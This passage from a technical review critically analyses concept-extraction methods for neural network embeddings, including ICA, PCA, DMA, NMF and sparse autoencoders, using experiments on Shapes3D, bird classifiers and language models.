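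Each decision is noisy. An object that faces almost straight ahead goes down the left or the right branch with equal probability. As it turns further left, the probability of the left branch rises along a sigmoid to almost 100%. The noise works the same way for the other attributes, though shape has no value halfway between a cylinder and a cube, and Leemann and colleagues don't explain how the sigmoid applies to it. Errors accumulate along the tree, so if each decision were wrong 10% of the time, about 27% of the labels would be wrong.

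The choice of pictures also raises the share of doubtful cases. Leemann and colleagues subsampled the dataset so that the factors follow a normal distribution around their middle values. By their formula, the five middle orientations out of 15, where labels are least reliable, make up 52% of the pictures instead of 33%.

The classifier was a simple convolutional network with a six-dimensional embedding. It trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 24 images, with a penalty on the embedding's squared length to keep the embedding from growing without limit. Its accuracy was close to the maximum possible with the noisy labels, though this doesn't establish that the scores were graded.

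DMA and IMA then learned four directions in the six-dimensional space. For comparison, Leemann and colleagues used the first four raw coordinates and the four "most prominent" components from PCA and from ICA. The raw coordinates have no meaningful order, so keeping the first four discards an arbitrary third of the embedding. It is also unclear what "most prominent" means for ICA, because its scores all have the same variance after whitening.

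### What an ideal classifier would store

The earlier calculation for a noisy decision tree applies here, if we assume that all four attributes have logistic noise with the same steepness $\beta$. Write $z_s$ for shape, $z_o$ for orientation, $z_c$ for object colour and $z_f$ for floor colour. The ideal class probabilities then depend on the picture only through

$$z_o, \qquad z_c, \qquad z_f, \qquad z_s + \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\cosh\frac{\beta z_f}{2} - \log\cosh\frac{\beta z_c}{2}\right).$$

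Each of the two colours matters in one branch. Only they leave a non-linear remainder, which ends up in the score for shape. An ideal embedding would therefore store shape with a small distortion and the other three attributes linearly.

This is a favourable case for ICA. The ideal classifier needs only four of the six dimensions, and the penalty on the embedding discourages use of the other two. ICA fails when the eight class means are equally spaced, forming a simplex, but that requires seven dimensions, so it cannot happen here.

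Training does little to push a real network towards this ideal for attributes that the tree ignores. If a cube has a 2% chance of a cylinder label, storing nothing about its colour raises the network's expected loss on that picture by at most 0.014. The network may therefore store object colour only for cylinders and leave the colour score near 0 for cubes. That score would then also contain information about shape, which would lower DCI even if the directions were right.

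### The scores

To correlate two factors, Leemann and colleagues scale both to the range 0 to 1 and favour pictures in which the difference between them is small. The favoured differences follow a normal curve with standard deviation $s$, so a smaller $s$ means a stronger correlation. For two colours that each have ten otherwise evenly spread values, $s = 0.1$, 0.15 and 0.2 give correlations of about 0.95, 0.89 and 0.81. The normal subsampling would make these correlations somewhat weaker.

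The table gives Leemann and colleagues' mean DCI scores over five random seeds, with standard errors. They computed the scores on uncorrelated pictures.

| Directions | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 0.15$ | $s = 0.2$ | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw axes | 0.238 ± 0.01 | 0.244 ± 0.01 | 0.247 ± 0.01 | 0.286 ± 0.02 |
| PCA | 0.238 ± 0.01 | 0.376 ± 0.03 | 0.373 ± 0.03 | 0.343 ± 0.03 |
| ICA | 0.409 ± 0.02 | 0.309 ± 0.02 | 0.311 ± 0.01 | 0.652 ± 0.00 |
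| IMA | 0.295 ± 0.01 | 0.302 ± 0.01 | 0.333 ± 0.04 | 0.266 ± 0.12 |
| DMA | 0.435 ± 0.01 | 0.411 ± 0.03 | 0.392 ± 0.02 | 0.369 ± 0.05 |

DCI is a harsh measure. If every score has one main attribute and spreads the rest of its importance evenly over the other three, a DCI of 0.652 means that the main attribute has 88% of the importance. DMA's best result, 0.435, corresponds to 77%, and 0.238 corresponds to 64%. Even the weakest directions in the table could each have a recognisable main attribute, but none of the results under correlation comes close to clean separation.

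Leemann and colleagues conclude that DMA outperforms ICA and the other methods at correlations of $s = 0.2$ and above. The standard errors support only part of this conclusion. The next table gives the differences between DMA and its two main competitors, with standard errors calculated as if all runs were independent.

| Difference in DCI | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 0.15$ | $s = 0.2$ | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
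| DMA minus ICA | 0.026 ± 0.022 | 0.102 ± 0.036 | 0.081 ± 0.022 | −0.283 ± 0.050 |
| DMA minus PCA | 0.197 ± 0.014 | 0.035 ± 0.042 | 0.019 ± 0.036 | 0.026 ± 0.058 |

DMA has the highest average in all three correlated settings, but it doesn't clearly beat the second-best method in any of them. That method is ICA at $s = 0.1$ and PCA at $s = 0.15$ and 0.2, where DMA does beat ICA fairly clearly. If every method ran on the same five networks, comparing them seed by seed could show more clearly whether DMA is better.

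PCA's result at $s = 0.1$ is identical to the result for the raw axes, including the standard error, although PCA scored about 0.37 at the neighbouring settings. This could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. Which one it is matters because $s = 0.1$ is the only setting where DMA is clearly ahead of PCA.

Without correlation, IMA's standard error is 0.12, so it could be well above or well below the raw axes. With correlation, IMA does better than the raw axes but worse than DMA.

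### Why ICA leads and then loses its lead

Leemann and colleagues attribute ICA's 0.652 to the clusters that training creates in the embedding, which make its distribution strongly non-Gaussian. That explanation is reasonable, but ICA could have worked without tight clusters. Even with the normal subsampling, orientation is cut off at its extreme values and has no long tails, so its excess kurtosis is about −0.64. A perfectly graded orientation score would have the same excess kurtosis, and a few thousand pictures are enough to distinguish that from 0. ICA's success therefore doesn't show whether the noisy labels produced graded scores or two-valued ones.

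If each of the two colours is treated as two-valued, split at its middle value, their correlations in the three correlated settings are about 0.86, 0.77 and 0.68, before any reduction from the normal subsampling. All three are above 0.55, the point past which the kurtosis-based search for both directions together finds the sum and difference of the attributes rather than approximations of the attributes themselves.

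This blending doesn't fully explain the fall. With four attributes, a score that depends equally on two of them has a disentanglement of 0.5. If ICA returned shape and orientation perfectly and blended only the two colours, its DCI would be

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5}{4} = 0.75.$$

Blending two attributes thus lowers an otherwise perfect solution's score by 0.25, whereas ICA's fell by 0.34, to 0.31, so its scores for shape and orientation were probably impure as well. The encoder may also be partly responsible, because a single blended colour score is almost good enough for both branches of the tree when the object and the floor nearly always belong to the same colour group. But DMA did no worse with correlation than without it, which is some evidence against severe merging. This evidence is weak because DMA scored too low to show that it had recovered both colours.

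ICA's rise to 0.409 at the strongest correlation is surprising, and at about 3.5 standard errors it is unlikely to be chance. Leemann and colleagues don't comment on it. One possible reason is that the difference between two highly correlated attributes is nearly always 0 and occasionally large. On the same two-valued assumption, its excess kurtosis is about 3 at $s = 0.2$, 6 at $s = 0.15$ and 12 at $s = 0.1$. ICA can easily find a direction with such high kurtosis, so the mixing may be confined to the two colours, leaving shape and orientation better separated. The score should then move back towards 0.75. The networks themselves may also differ, since each setting needs newly trained ones. The importance matrices behind the DCI scores would help decide between these explanations, because they record which attributes each direction mixes.

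### Why DMA is steady but low

DMA's average varies by only 0.066 across the four settings, roughly what its standard errors would explain. The theory predicts this stability, but most pairs of these attributes violate the theory's condition that each pixel depends on at most one factor.

Object colour and floor colour come closest to satisfying the condition, because they change different parts of the picture. Shape and object colour both affect the object's pixels, and shape also overlaps with floor colour because a different outline covers or reveals parts of the floor. An upright cylinder looks the same from every side, so a network needs the surrounding room to label its orientation correctly. Orientation therefore overlaps with floor colour too, because turning the view moves the edges of the floor.

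DMA is therefore well suited to separating the two colours, which ICA would be expected to confuse, but poorly suited to separating the other attributes. That would explain why its score is stable but low. The experiment's choice of correlated pair also favours DMA. If shape and object colour were correlated instead, DMA would have much less basis for separating them.

### Two descriptions of the same experiment

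The main text and the appendix disagree about which attributes set the label and which ones are correlated.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that set the label | shape, orientation, object colour, wall colour | shape, orientation, object colour, floor colour |
| Correlated pair | floor colour and background (wall) colour | object colour and floor colour |
| How the correlation arises | small differences between factor values, set by $s$ | a higher chance that both attributes take the same binary value |

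In the main text's version, floor colour has no effect on the label. The four attributes that do affect it remain independent of each other at every value of $s$, so a classifier that stored only those four would give ICA the same kind of data with or without the correlation. The classifier might use the floor as a substitute for the wall, but that would only make the wall score less accurate, without blending two of the four attributes that enter DCI.

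In the appendix's version, both correlated colours affect the label, so ICA should perform poorly. The large fall in ICA's score fits this version better, and the decision tree in the appendix also uses floor colour. The main text's wording may be left over from the autoencoder experiments, which did correlate floor and wall colour. Leemann and colleagues published their code, so it should be possible to check which version is correct.

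It is also unclear whether a picture keeps its noisy label or gets a new one each time it appears. This probably made little difference. The network saw 240,000 pictures in total, and Shapes3D contains 480,000, so with even sampling about four fifths of the pictures it saw would have been new. But correlation makes repeats more common. At $s = 0.1$, a picture whose two correlated colours match exactly would appear about 2.4 times on average.

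A small network trained on each example only a few times has little opportunity to memorise individual labels. Many practical classifiers are trained on the same wrong labels hundreds of times, so the results may not apply to them.

### Runs that would separate the causes

Leemann and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained on clean labels, so the experiment tests recovery under boundary noise but doesn't measure the noise's effect. Clean labels and uniform noise with the same overall error rate would be the natural comparisons. The earlier calculations suggest that both would push the scores towards two values. Without correlation, ICA should then do at least as well as it does under boundary noise, while DMA should do worse because gradients inside tight clusters are weak. If DMA did equally well on clean labels, the suggested benefit of boundary noise for gradient methods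 would be doubtful.

The correlation at which DMA overtakes ICA is also unknown, because no setting falls between zero and about 0.8. A run at $s = 0.4$, a correlation of about 0.46, would fall in the middle of this gap. Leemann and colleagues found that their methods began to beat the alternatives reliably at this value with autoencoders. A classifier's embedding has a different distribution, so the crossover could be elsewhere.

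Training the encoder and fitting ICA on different pictures could show whether the encoder was damaged or the recovery method failed. One test would train the classifier on pictures with correlated attributes, then fit ICA on pictures with independent attributes. If DCI returned to about 0.65, the encoder must have kept the attributes separate, and the correlation only disrupted ICA. If DCI stayed near 0.31, the encoder would be the more likely cause. A second test, training the encoder on independent attributes and fitting ICA on correlated ones, would directly measure ICA's own error.

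A supervised reference would also help. Because the factors are known, linear regression on independent pictures could estimate how well any four directions can recover them from this embedding. Without that estimate, DMA's 0.435 might be close to the best possible result for a damaged embedding or far below what a good one allows.

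## Methods on larger classifiers

The Shapes3D classifier had a six-coordinate embedding, and the true factors of its pictures were known. Photograph classifiers usually have embeddings with hundreds of coordinates and images whose true factors are not listed. Researchers therefore compare the recovered concepts with human annotations, or check whether those concepts preserve the classifier's predictions. Both checks are weaker than they seem. In Leemann and colleagues' largest experiment, random directions did as well as most of the methods.

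### Bird attributes and a random baseline

That experiment uses a ResNet50 with a 512-coordinate embedding and 77.47% accuracy, trained on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The dataset has annotations for 312 attributes, such as "primary colour: white". Leemann and colleagues looked for 30 directions, averaged each direction's scores over the images of each species, and compared the resulting ranking of species with the ranking by each attribute. They evaluated each direction by its rank correlation with the attribute that fits best. DMA found one direction with white birds at one end and black birds at the other.

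The table gives the average correlation for the best 1, 10, 20 and 30 directions. ACE clusters the embeddings of image segments, and ConceptSHAP looks for directions that together suffice for the classifier's predictions.

| Directions | Best 1 | Best 10 | Best 20 | Best 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.585 | 0.559 |
| PCA | 0.789 | 0.602 | 0.497 | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.515 | 0.442 | 0.412 | 0.390 |
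| ACE | 0.623 | 0.579 | 0.550 | 0.527 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.655 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.545 |
| IMA | 0.657 | 0.601 | 0.564 | 0.535 |
| DMA, plain gradients | 0.701 | 0.626 | 0.585 | 0.559 |
| DMA, integrated gradients | 0.710 | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.587 |

The rows for random directions and integrated gradients come from an earlier version of the study. The caption of the final table still mentions a random baseline, but the table has no row for one.

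Choosing the best of 312 attributes produces a sizeable correlation even for meaningless scores. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 200 species has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the largest of 312 such correlations is typically about 0.2. Every number in the table is far above 0.2, so the methods would appear to succeed if the first row were left out.

Random directions score so highly because species are not independent. Gulls resemble other gulls in the embedding and in most of their attributes, so any direction that separates gulls from sparrows will correlate with some attribute. If there were only 30 to 40 unrelated species, chance alone would produce correlations of 0.5 to 0.56. The relevant chance level is therefore the score of random directions in the same embedding. Joshi and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the score of a random encoder.

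By that standard, DMA with plain gradients did no better than chance on average over 20 or 30 directions, although its best few directions did slightly better. ICA, ACE, ConceptSHAP and IMA were below the random baseline throughout. PCA's best direction was clearly better than a random one, but its average fell below the baseline by the tenth direction.

Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference image, raised DMA's average to 0.587. That is about three standard errors above random directions, if the five runs of each were independent. The same averaging did not consistently help on autoencoders. The improvement here fits the idea that plain gradients carry little signal inside a classifier's tight clusters, though a gain of 0.028 is small.

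ICA probably does poorly because there are so many classes. A direction that separates one species from the other 199 has an excess kurtosis of about 195, so ICA, which searches for non-Gaussian directions, should strongly favour it over one that follows plumage colour. The order of the other 199 species along such a direction is mostly noise. Whitening may also hurt, because it removes the uneven variance that lets each random direction pick up some of the broadest differences between birds. Leemann and colleagues attribute PCA's decline to its requiring perpendicular directions. The low variance of its later components could also contribute.

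The measure also gives high scores to directions that mix attributes, and a random baseline doesn't fix this. A direction that blends two independent attributes equally has a correlation of about 0.7 with each, as high as DMA's best direction with plain gradients. DCI would penalise such a blend, but the best match considers only one attribute.

### One factorisation, different constraints

Most concept methods for image classifiers don't use gradients or independence. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats them all as dictionary learning, which rebuilds embeddings from a limited set of vectors. Let the rows of $E$ be the embeddings of $N$ images. The task is to find matrices $U$ and $V$ that minimise

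$$\lVert E - UV \rVert_F^2.$$

The rows of $V$ are $r$ concept vectors, and row $n$ of $U$ lists the amount of each concept in image $n$. In the earlier notation, the rows of $V$ estimate the columns of the mixing matrix $D$. They can therefore be used to add a concept to an embedding, but if they aren't perpendicular, projecting an embedding onto one of them can give a score that mixes several concepts.

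Without a constraint, the factorization $UV$ has the same ambiguity as the two-factor example, because $UV = (UA^{-1})(AV)$ for any invertible $A$. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2024) lists the constraints that distinguish the methods.

| Method | Constraint | Assumption about an image |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | concept vectors are perpendicular | any amount of every concept, positive or negative |
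| k-means | each row of $U$ has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | exactly one concept |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | no negative entries in $U$ or $V$ | concepts add up and never cancel |
| Sparse autoencoder | a network computes $U$, with few non-zero entries per row | a few concepts out of many |

PCA computes concept amounts as a linear function of the embedding. K-means and non-negative factorisation compute them non-linearly, but still reconstruct the embedding linearly from the amounts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that this non-linearity may be essential for extracting good concepts. The non-linearity could help with the merged CIFAR-10 classes, where finding airplanes and dogs without labels required a non-linear step, but it doesn't by itself determine which concepts are right.

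Squires and Ravikumar offer a general way to work out what a constraint determines. They describe concept extraction as identifying a model with two parts, a distribution of concepts and a rule that turns concepts into embeddings. If two models produce the same distribution of embeddings, no amount of data can distinguish them. Under certain conditions on the rule, any two such models differ only by a transformation of the concepts. This transformation must turn one permitted distribution into another and one permitted rule into another. The concepts remain ambiguous up to the transformations that meet both requirements.

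If the rule is linear and $r$ is no larger than the embedding's dimension, the rule permits every invertible matrix. The assumption about concepts then has to exclude the matrices that don't recover them.

- If the amounts can take every non-negative value, the only matrices that map this region onto itself reorder the concepts and rescale them.
- If at most $k$ of the $r$ concepts are present at once, with $k$ below $r$ and every choice of $k$ possible, the only matrices that keep all such lists sparse also just reorder and rescale.
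- If each image has exactly one concept, as in k-means, there is nothing to mix, and only the names of the clusters remain open.

These results concern unlimited data from a model that meets the assumption. They don't guarantee that an algorithm will find the answer, or that the concepts in a classifier are sparse or non-negative in the required way.

The framework also covers noise, which creates a different ambiguity. Squires and Ravikumar use an example to show that data alone can't separate variation in the concepts from noise in the measurement. If a measurement takes two values equally often, two equally common concepts could each cause one value. The same data could also come from a concept that is present in three quarters of the images and, when present, causes the first value two times out of three, with the second value occurring in all other cases. Similarly, the spread within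 a cluster of embeddings could be either an attribute or noise.

### K-means

K-means assigns each embedding to the nearest of $r$ centroids, moves each centroid to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. *SCoCCA* (2026) uses k-means as a baseline, taking the centroids as concept vectors and giving each new image the concept of its nearest centroid.

K-means assigns each image only one concept, so it cannot label an object as both red and facing right. With four clusters it returns the four combinations of colour and orientation, and with as many clusters as classes it can return the classes. With two clusters, splitting by colour and splitting by orientation are equally good when the encoder stores the attributes in perpendicular directions of equal strength. If k-means splits by orientation, the line between the centroids points along $d_1 + \rho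 d_2$. Correlation therefore mixes colour into the orientation direction, exactly as it does for a pattern-based concept vector, even though every image is in the right group.

Complete neural collapse makes the choice of groups arbitrary. Suppose $C$ equally common classes have means at the same distance $s$ from each other. A cluster that contains $m$ whole classes adds $\frac{m-1}{2}s^2$ to the error, counting each class once, so the total for $r$ clusters is

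$$\frac{C - r}{2}\,s^2$$

however the classes are grouped. Putting red-left with red-right costs exactly as much as putting it with blue-right.

ACE partly avoids this by cutting images into segments and clustering the segments' embeddings. A segment that shows only a wheel can have a different embedding from the whole car, so the clusters can correspond to parts and textures. However, ACE depends on the encoder producing meaningful embeddings for isolated segments, and Leemann and colleagues note that it requires a network that is insensitive to scale and position.

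### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Many networks end their encoder with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so their embeddings have no negative entries. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires $U$ and $V$ to have no negative entries either, so each embedding is a sum of parts that cannot cancel one another. PCA can rebuild an embedding with negative values, which such a network could never produce. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* recommends NMF as a compromise between k-means, which is extremely sparse, and PCA, which gives every image some amount of every concept.

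Non-negativity alone often leaves the concepts mixed. Suppose "red" adds $(1, 0.2)$ to the embedding and "striped" adds $(0.2, 1)$. NMF can rebuild every embedding perfectly with these two vectors or with $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If an image has amounts $z_1$ of red and $z_2$ of striped, the second solution gives $z_1 + 0.2z_2$ and $0.2z_1 + z_2$, which each blend the two concepts.

The factorization is unique if every concept has at least one image that shows it alone and one coordinate that responds to it alone. These images and coordinates form a diagonal block of $E$, and two non-negative matrices can only multiply to a full-rank diagonal matrix if neither mixes concepts. In this ideal case, correlation between concepts does no harm as long as these images exist, even if they are rare. The same is true for methods that use the edges of the embedding cloud. If red objects are always striped,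 no image shows redness alone, and uniqueness is no longer guaranteed. An attribute with two opposite values, such as left and right, needs two concepts because the amounts can't be negative.

Researchers often run NMF on images from a single class to learn which parts the classifier recognises. Complete collapse would make this useless, because every row of $E$ would equal the class mean, and any way of dividing that vector into non-negative pieces would fit perfectly. CRAFT, a widely used NMF method, factorises the embeddings of cropped images, which need not collapse even if the embeddings of whole images do.

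### Preserving the classifier's predictions

A small error in the rebuilt embedding can still change the classifier's answer. Suppose the weight vectors for "train" and "bus" differ by a vector of length 10. An error of 0.3 along that vector changes the log-odds by 3, which is enough to turn a 73% probability of a train into 12%. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore add a penalty to NMF:

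$$\min_{U, V \geq 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E - UV \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q).$$

Here $p$ contains the class probabilities for the original embeddings and $q$ those for the reconstructed ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if the two agree. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. The reconstruction error gives such a bound only if the weights are also bounded.

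They tested this on a ResNet-34, using photographs from ImageNet and COCO that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy stayed at 100% in every class tested when the embeddings were rebuilt with FACE, but with CRAFT it fell to 40% for the class "train". It also dropped notably with ICE, an earlier NMF method. The methods sometimes ranked concepts differently as well. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first.

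CRAFT's failure is informative because an explanation is hard to trust if the network classifies the reconstructed embeddings differently from the originals. FACE's success is less informative, since FACE optimises partly for agreement with the classifier. Its penalty can affect which information the factorisation keeps, but it can't separate mixed concepts, because it depends only on the product $UV$. That product stays the same if we replace $U$ by $UA^{-1}$ and $V$ by $AV$, so if both new matrices are non-negative, FACE's objective doesn't favour the original concepts over the blends.

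Bhusal and colleagues also measure how quickly accuracy falls when they delete the most important concepts, and report that FACE does better than existing methods. A concept vector equal to the class mean would do well on this test too, because deleting it removes nearly everything that identifies the class. The test measures a concept's influence on the prediction, and a blend of two attributes can have more influence than either one.

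Schrodi and colleagues replaced the last layer of several classifiers with a new one whose only inputs are an image's similarities to the NMF concept vectors. A gate sets small similarities to zero, so each decision uses few concepts.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | With gated concepts | Without the gate | Concepts used per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.0% | 79.6% | 21 of 3,000 |
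| ResNet-18, CUB | 76.7% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 81 of 200 |
| ResNet-18, Places-365 | 53.7% | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51 of 1,825 |

The small loss of accuracy shows that the concepts keep most of the information about the label, but random vectors might keep it too. On ImageNet, the concept vectors outnumber the embedding's 2,048 coordinates, so almost any set of that size would preserve the whole embedding. On CUB, the means of the 200 classes span at most 199 dimensions, and 200 random directions would generally be enough to tell them apart. Keeping the loss small with only 21 concepts per ImageNet picture is harder, and repeating that test with random vectors would show how much of the result depends on NMF.

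Editing the images gives better evidence about what concepts mean. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the embedding's similarity to the "saw blade" concept fell considerably. After they removed an ostrich's head and neck, the two matching concepts were no longer among the five most similar. Larger sets of edits could test for blends directly, by changing one attribute and checking that the scores for other concepts stay the same.

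### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of concept vectors together with a small network that decides which of them to use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. For an embedding $e$, it computes

$$u = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,u + b_{\text{dec}},$$

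and training minimises

$$\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |u_j|.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the concept vectors, and each entry of $u$ is called a latent. The function $\sigma$ typically replaces negative values with zero. A common variant, Top-K, keeps only the $k$ largest latents and drops the penalty. Because latents can't be negative, each can only add its vector, so left and right again need one latent each. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the region containing the rebuilt embeddings as a sparse non-negative cone.

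Latents can outnumber coordinates. Zhou and Klindt's sparse-recovery theorem gives conditions under which the sparse amounts are still unique, but doesn't show that training finds them. Squires and Ravikumar cite findings that the same sparse autoencoder can learn very different concepts from the same data when trained from a different random seed.

When embeddings form clusters, the sparsity penalty favours latents that detect classes over latents that detect attributes, provided the autoencoder has enough latents for every class. Suppose red, blue, left and right each have a perpendicular concept vector of length 1. Rebuilding the embedding of a red object facing left from its attributes takes two active latents, with a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent for the class "red-left" can rebuild the same embedding with a penalty of $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. With three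 attributes, the penalties are $3\lambda$ and about $1.73\lambda$.

Limiting the number of latents would counteract this. Representing ten two-valued attributes separately takes 20 latents, while representing each combination of them takes 1,024. But choosing the right limit requires knowing the attributes.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured how many latents it takes to pick out a concept, using image embeddings from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and text embeddings from Yelp reviews. The concepts were labels such as "tench" (a fish), "chain saw" and "1-star". An input counted as showing the concept only if all the chosen latents were active. For 12 of 15 concepts, the best result came from a single latent of a Top-K autoencoder. In autoencoders without the Top-K rule, 13 of the 15 concepts needed several latents.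 Among autoencoders of the same width, the number needed rose with the number of latents active per input (rank correlation 0.76 to 0.82).

This agrees with the calculation that sparsity leads to class detectors. The experiment provides little evidence about attributes that cut across classes, such as colour, because it tested the labels themselves.

### Correlated features in sparse autoencoders

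Sparse autoencoders do not require concepts to be independent, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that whether they are safe against correlation depends on their width. They built inputs from two perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, with the first present 25% of the time. Ideally, an autoencoder with only one latent would use it to follow one feature and ignore the other.

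When the features were independent, the latent did exactly that. When the second feature could occur only together with the first, the latent included some of the second feature, and its cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. A positive correlation also caused hedging when the sparsity penalty was weak, but a stronger penalty prevented it. With a negative correlation, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this.

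The reconstruction error explains why. Suppose the first feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with the second in 10%, and a single latent rebuilds inputs along one direction at angle $\theta$ from the first feature. The error is smallest when

$$0.3\cos^2\theta + 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

is largest, which happens at $\theta = 17°$. If the two percentages are swapped, the best angle is 40°. Rebuilding both features imperfectly costs less than rebuilding one perfectly, just as PCA prefers the direction with the most variance.

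When the autoencoder had a latent for each feature, it learned both features correctly, even when they were positively or negatively correlated. PCA and ICA can't do this because their scores must be uncorrelated. Inputs that contain one feature without the other reveal that feature's direction, so the sparse autoencoder relies on rare combinations in much the same way as NMF.

If one feature never occurs without the other, a wider autoencoder causes a different error called absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on cases that have a more specific latent. In a bird classifier, for example, a latent for white plumage might not activate on snowy egrets because that species has its own latent. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, and widening the autoencoder makes it worse but reduces hedging. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train smaller groups of latents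 to reconstruct the input on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

To measure hedging in real networks, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old concept vectors moved along the new ones, subtracting the movement expected along random directions. On the language model Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, and some remained at 65,536. An image classifier may encode far fewer features than a language model, so a moderately wide autoencoder might avoid most hedging, but it would then be more prone to absorption and to learning latents that detect whole classes.

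Correlated latents also appear in vision networks. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained four types of sparse autoencoder with 200 latents on Imagenette embeddings, and in all four some latents tended to be active together across concepts. One type, SpaDE, found recognisable parts such as fish fins and dogs' ears. The embeddings came from DINOv2, which was trained without class labels, so no cross-entropy loss pulled each class towards a single point. Latents that are active together are not necessarily wrong, because true attributes can be correlated too.

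### ICA on language models

ICA did badly on the bird classifier, but it can find readable directions in other networks. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied it to three language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected a million activations, the vectors that a model computes at individual positions in a text. They scaled every activation to length 1 before whitening so that a few very large ones would not dominate. They also accepted a fit once most directions had stopped changing. For GPT-2 Small, these changes raised the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 of 12.

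The directions were much less Gaussian than random ones, and human annotators could link them to word forms, grammar, set phrases and topics. When a few directions were used to detect labelled concepts, ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. ICA outperformed the public autoencoders when Liu and Han altered a small or moderate number of directions to selectively disrupt one concept.

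Language models differ from collapsed classifiers in ways that favour ICA. Neural collapse is less likely in them because the same words can have many continuations. Many linguistic concepts are also rare and occur in many contexts, which gives their directions heavy tails without tying them to a single output class. In a bird classifier, by contrast, the most heavy-tailed directions can be species detectors.

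The amount of data also differs. A million activations provide about 1,300 examples for each of GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates, while CUB has about 23 images per coordinate. Running ICA on embeddings of a much larger image collection, with the same scaling and with random directions for comparison, would help show whether it failed on birds mainly because of the shortage of images or because of the clustering.
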